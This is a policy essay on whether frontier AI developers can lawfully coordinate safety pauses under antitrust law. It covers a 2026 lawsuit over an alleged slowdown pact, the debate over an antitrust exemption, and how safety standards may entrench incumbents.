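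*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines several versions of a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses, the others pause work on similar models, and all resume once they have met a safety threshold. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but a formal agreement could be illegal per se. The scheme is easier to defend if each company instead signs a separate contract with the same auditor, although one company's failed test still holds back another's product.

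A pause works best when companies commit to it, notify one another, allow verification and face consequences for defecting. But a plaintiff could use each of those features to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

Good intentions may not be a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a closely monitored pause that prevents a catastrophe. Lawyers would still have to warn a company about years of litigation and triple damages.

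Regulators have good reason to be sceptical when rivals discuss safety or pollution together. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over an agreement with Daimler, which escaped a fine by revealing it. The three companies had used technical meetings to agree not to clean diesel exhaust any better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. AI developers could similarly treat a common safety standard as an upper limit.

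Concentration also weakens the legal position of a safety agreement. EU rules automatically exempt some joint research between competitors, but only if their combined market share is no more than 25%. Any group large enough to cover most frontier development would exceed that limit.

#### The argument over an exemption in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Two days later, Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, revealed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks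 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that they illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. It does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs say the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to companies asking the government for rules.

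Claims like this can become expensive. If a slowdown made a monthly subscription worth $1 less per month to ten million people for six months, the loss would be $60 million, and the companies could owe three times that, or $180 million. The plaintiffs would first have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, and supporting a slowdown in public is not the same as agreeing to one. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship models in November.

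The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. If a court accepted that reasoning, it could create legal risk for safety policies that promise restraint only if rivals do the same. These promises are easiest to make in a small group, where each company can watch and respond to the others, and competition lawyers worry about small groups for the same reason.

The Trump administration has been hostile to a broad antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson's personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once. By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's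 *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* describes scepticism in Europe too, but it also quotes a senior American official who wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

Some legislators prefer a much narrower exemption. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect companies that share information about threats. Senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). An exemption for threat information would remove some uncertainty, but sharing such information is the kind of cooperation least likely to break antitrust law, and the exemption would not protect a joint delay.

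Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and several wanted guidance from the authorities. Companies can already ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The Mercatus Center discusses another existing tool, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government within 90 days of signing a written agreement risk paying only actual damages instead of triple damages. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that developers have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests.

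Guidance is probably enough for shared research and common tests. For a joint delay, Felstead prefers a statute that requires developers to stop when a model reaches a specified capability, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. But that would no longer be a voluntary agreement. A company can also slow down alone without an antitrust problem, as Anthropic did in November, though this leaves its rivals free to continue.

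### Protecting incumbents from newcomers

Safety standards often have fixed costs, which are a bigger burden for small companies. If testing and audits cost $10 million a year, they take up 0.05% of revenue at a developer that brings in $20 billion, and 20% at a start-up that brings in $50 million. An established company might therefore support a standard that costs it money, because it costs smaller competitors a much larger share of their revenue.

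In a voluntary scheme, the start-up can refuse to sign. The burden of complying becomes a barrier when large customers, insurers or government buyers accept only signatories, or when a legislature turns the code into law. These are also some of the most effective ways to make companies keep their promises, so a government that wants to strengthen a code has to consider which companies can afford to comply.

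Entry was difficult before governments proposed any of these standards. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek found significant barriers to entry for the most advanced models. Because the same model can do so many kinds of work, they warned that the leaders might eventually compete for the entire economy instead of a single market. They also warned that competition could make AI less safe, since companies fighting to dominate the market might rush out unsafe models. They therefore recommended both safety guardrails and measures to keep the market competitive.

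Later evidence supports part of this. The cost of training the newest models has kept rising, and the strongest public ones still come from three companies. But matching an older model has become much cheaper, so the barrier to entry is high for the newest models and falls quickly for older ones. Partnerships between developers and cloud companies may also be less harmful than they look. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues that they most likely reflect an efficient division of labour, in which large platforms supply money and computing power to developers that lack both.

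Amodei rejects the charge that Anthropic wants rules to keep competitors out. In an exchange on X in August 2026, he pointed out that California's SB 53 has a revenue threshold of $500 million and that Anthropic favours lighter tests for models behind the frontier. He said the law completely exempts companies below the threshold, which is a slight overstatement. A smaller company that trains a model above the law's computing threshold must still publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. But the most expensive duties fall on large developers, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to burden start-ups.

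A slowdown raises the same concern. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. If every company slowed equally, the leader would keep its lead. Amodei prefers a version that would restrain only the best models and let the others catch up, which would hurt Anthropic more than its challengers. Which version the companies would sign matters more than their motives.

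#### Should governments keep the market concentrated?

Easier agreement with a few firms doesn't justify protecting those firms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going from six developers to three would raise the chance of a useful agreement from 50% to 60%, and that the agreement would prevent $20 billion of harm. The expected benefit of having fewer developers is then $2 billion. If weaker competition cost customers $3 billion, the change would be a mistake. It could be worthwhile if the agreement prevented a much larger catastrophe, but a danger that serious is also a strong reason to pass a law, which can bind developers whether there are three or six.

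Governments can use existing market concentration without adding to it by negotiating with today's leading firms, making the agreement easy for newcomers to join, and opposing mergers on the usual grounds. An agreement that works only while newcomers stay out would become less useful as dangerous capabilities became cheaper to reproduce.

### Comparing the remedies

A size threshold is the easiest way to protect newcomers. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) describes an American draft that focuses on frontier developers and does not directly cover most companies that only use AI. Revenue is a poor guide to danger, though, because a small developer can release a dangerous model. A rule could base safety duties on a model's capabilities and use revenue only to decide which developers get reduced paperwork or subsidised testing. A threshold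 also does not strengthen weak terms for the companies above it.

Public drafting makes capture easier to detect. If officials published every draft, every company's comments and the reason for each change, outsiders could see whether a requirement disappeared soon after a developer objected to it. The EU published its drafts, but Meta's paper criticising one of them was confidential. Openness takes time and does not give a charity the same resources as Google, so it works best alongside funding for independent experts. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse, and they also want safety talks between companies to follow a deliberate structure.

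Independent auditors can reduce the companies' information advantage. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI has said it will match this (Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). An evaluator can also check several rivals without passing their product plans between them, which lowers the legal risk. But auditors can only check the terms that the companies accepted. In the United States, one of 11 AI bills that cleared House committees in the summer of 2026 would require outside audits, but none of the 11 had reached a vote by mid-September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

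Making the government a party to the agreement could help with both weak terms and competition law, but officials would need to bring their own experts, see the companies' evidence and be able to impose rules if talks failed. Official encouragement alone gives companies little legal protection, and the lawsuit over the slowdown stresses that no agency had compelled the companies to act. This remedy depends most on the government's competence and independence, because officials who are close to the industry could give a weak agreement more authority than it deserves.
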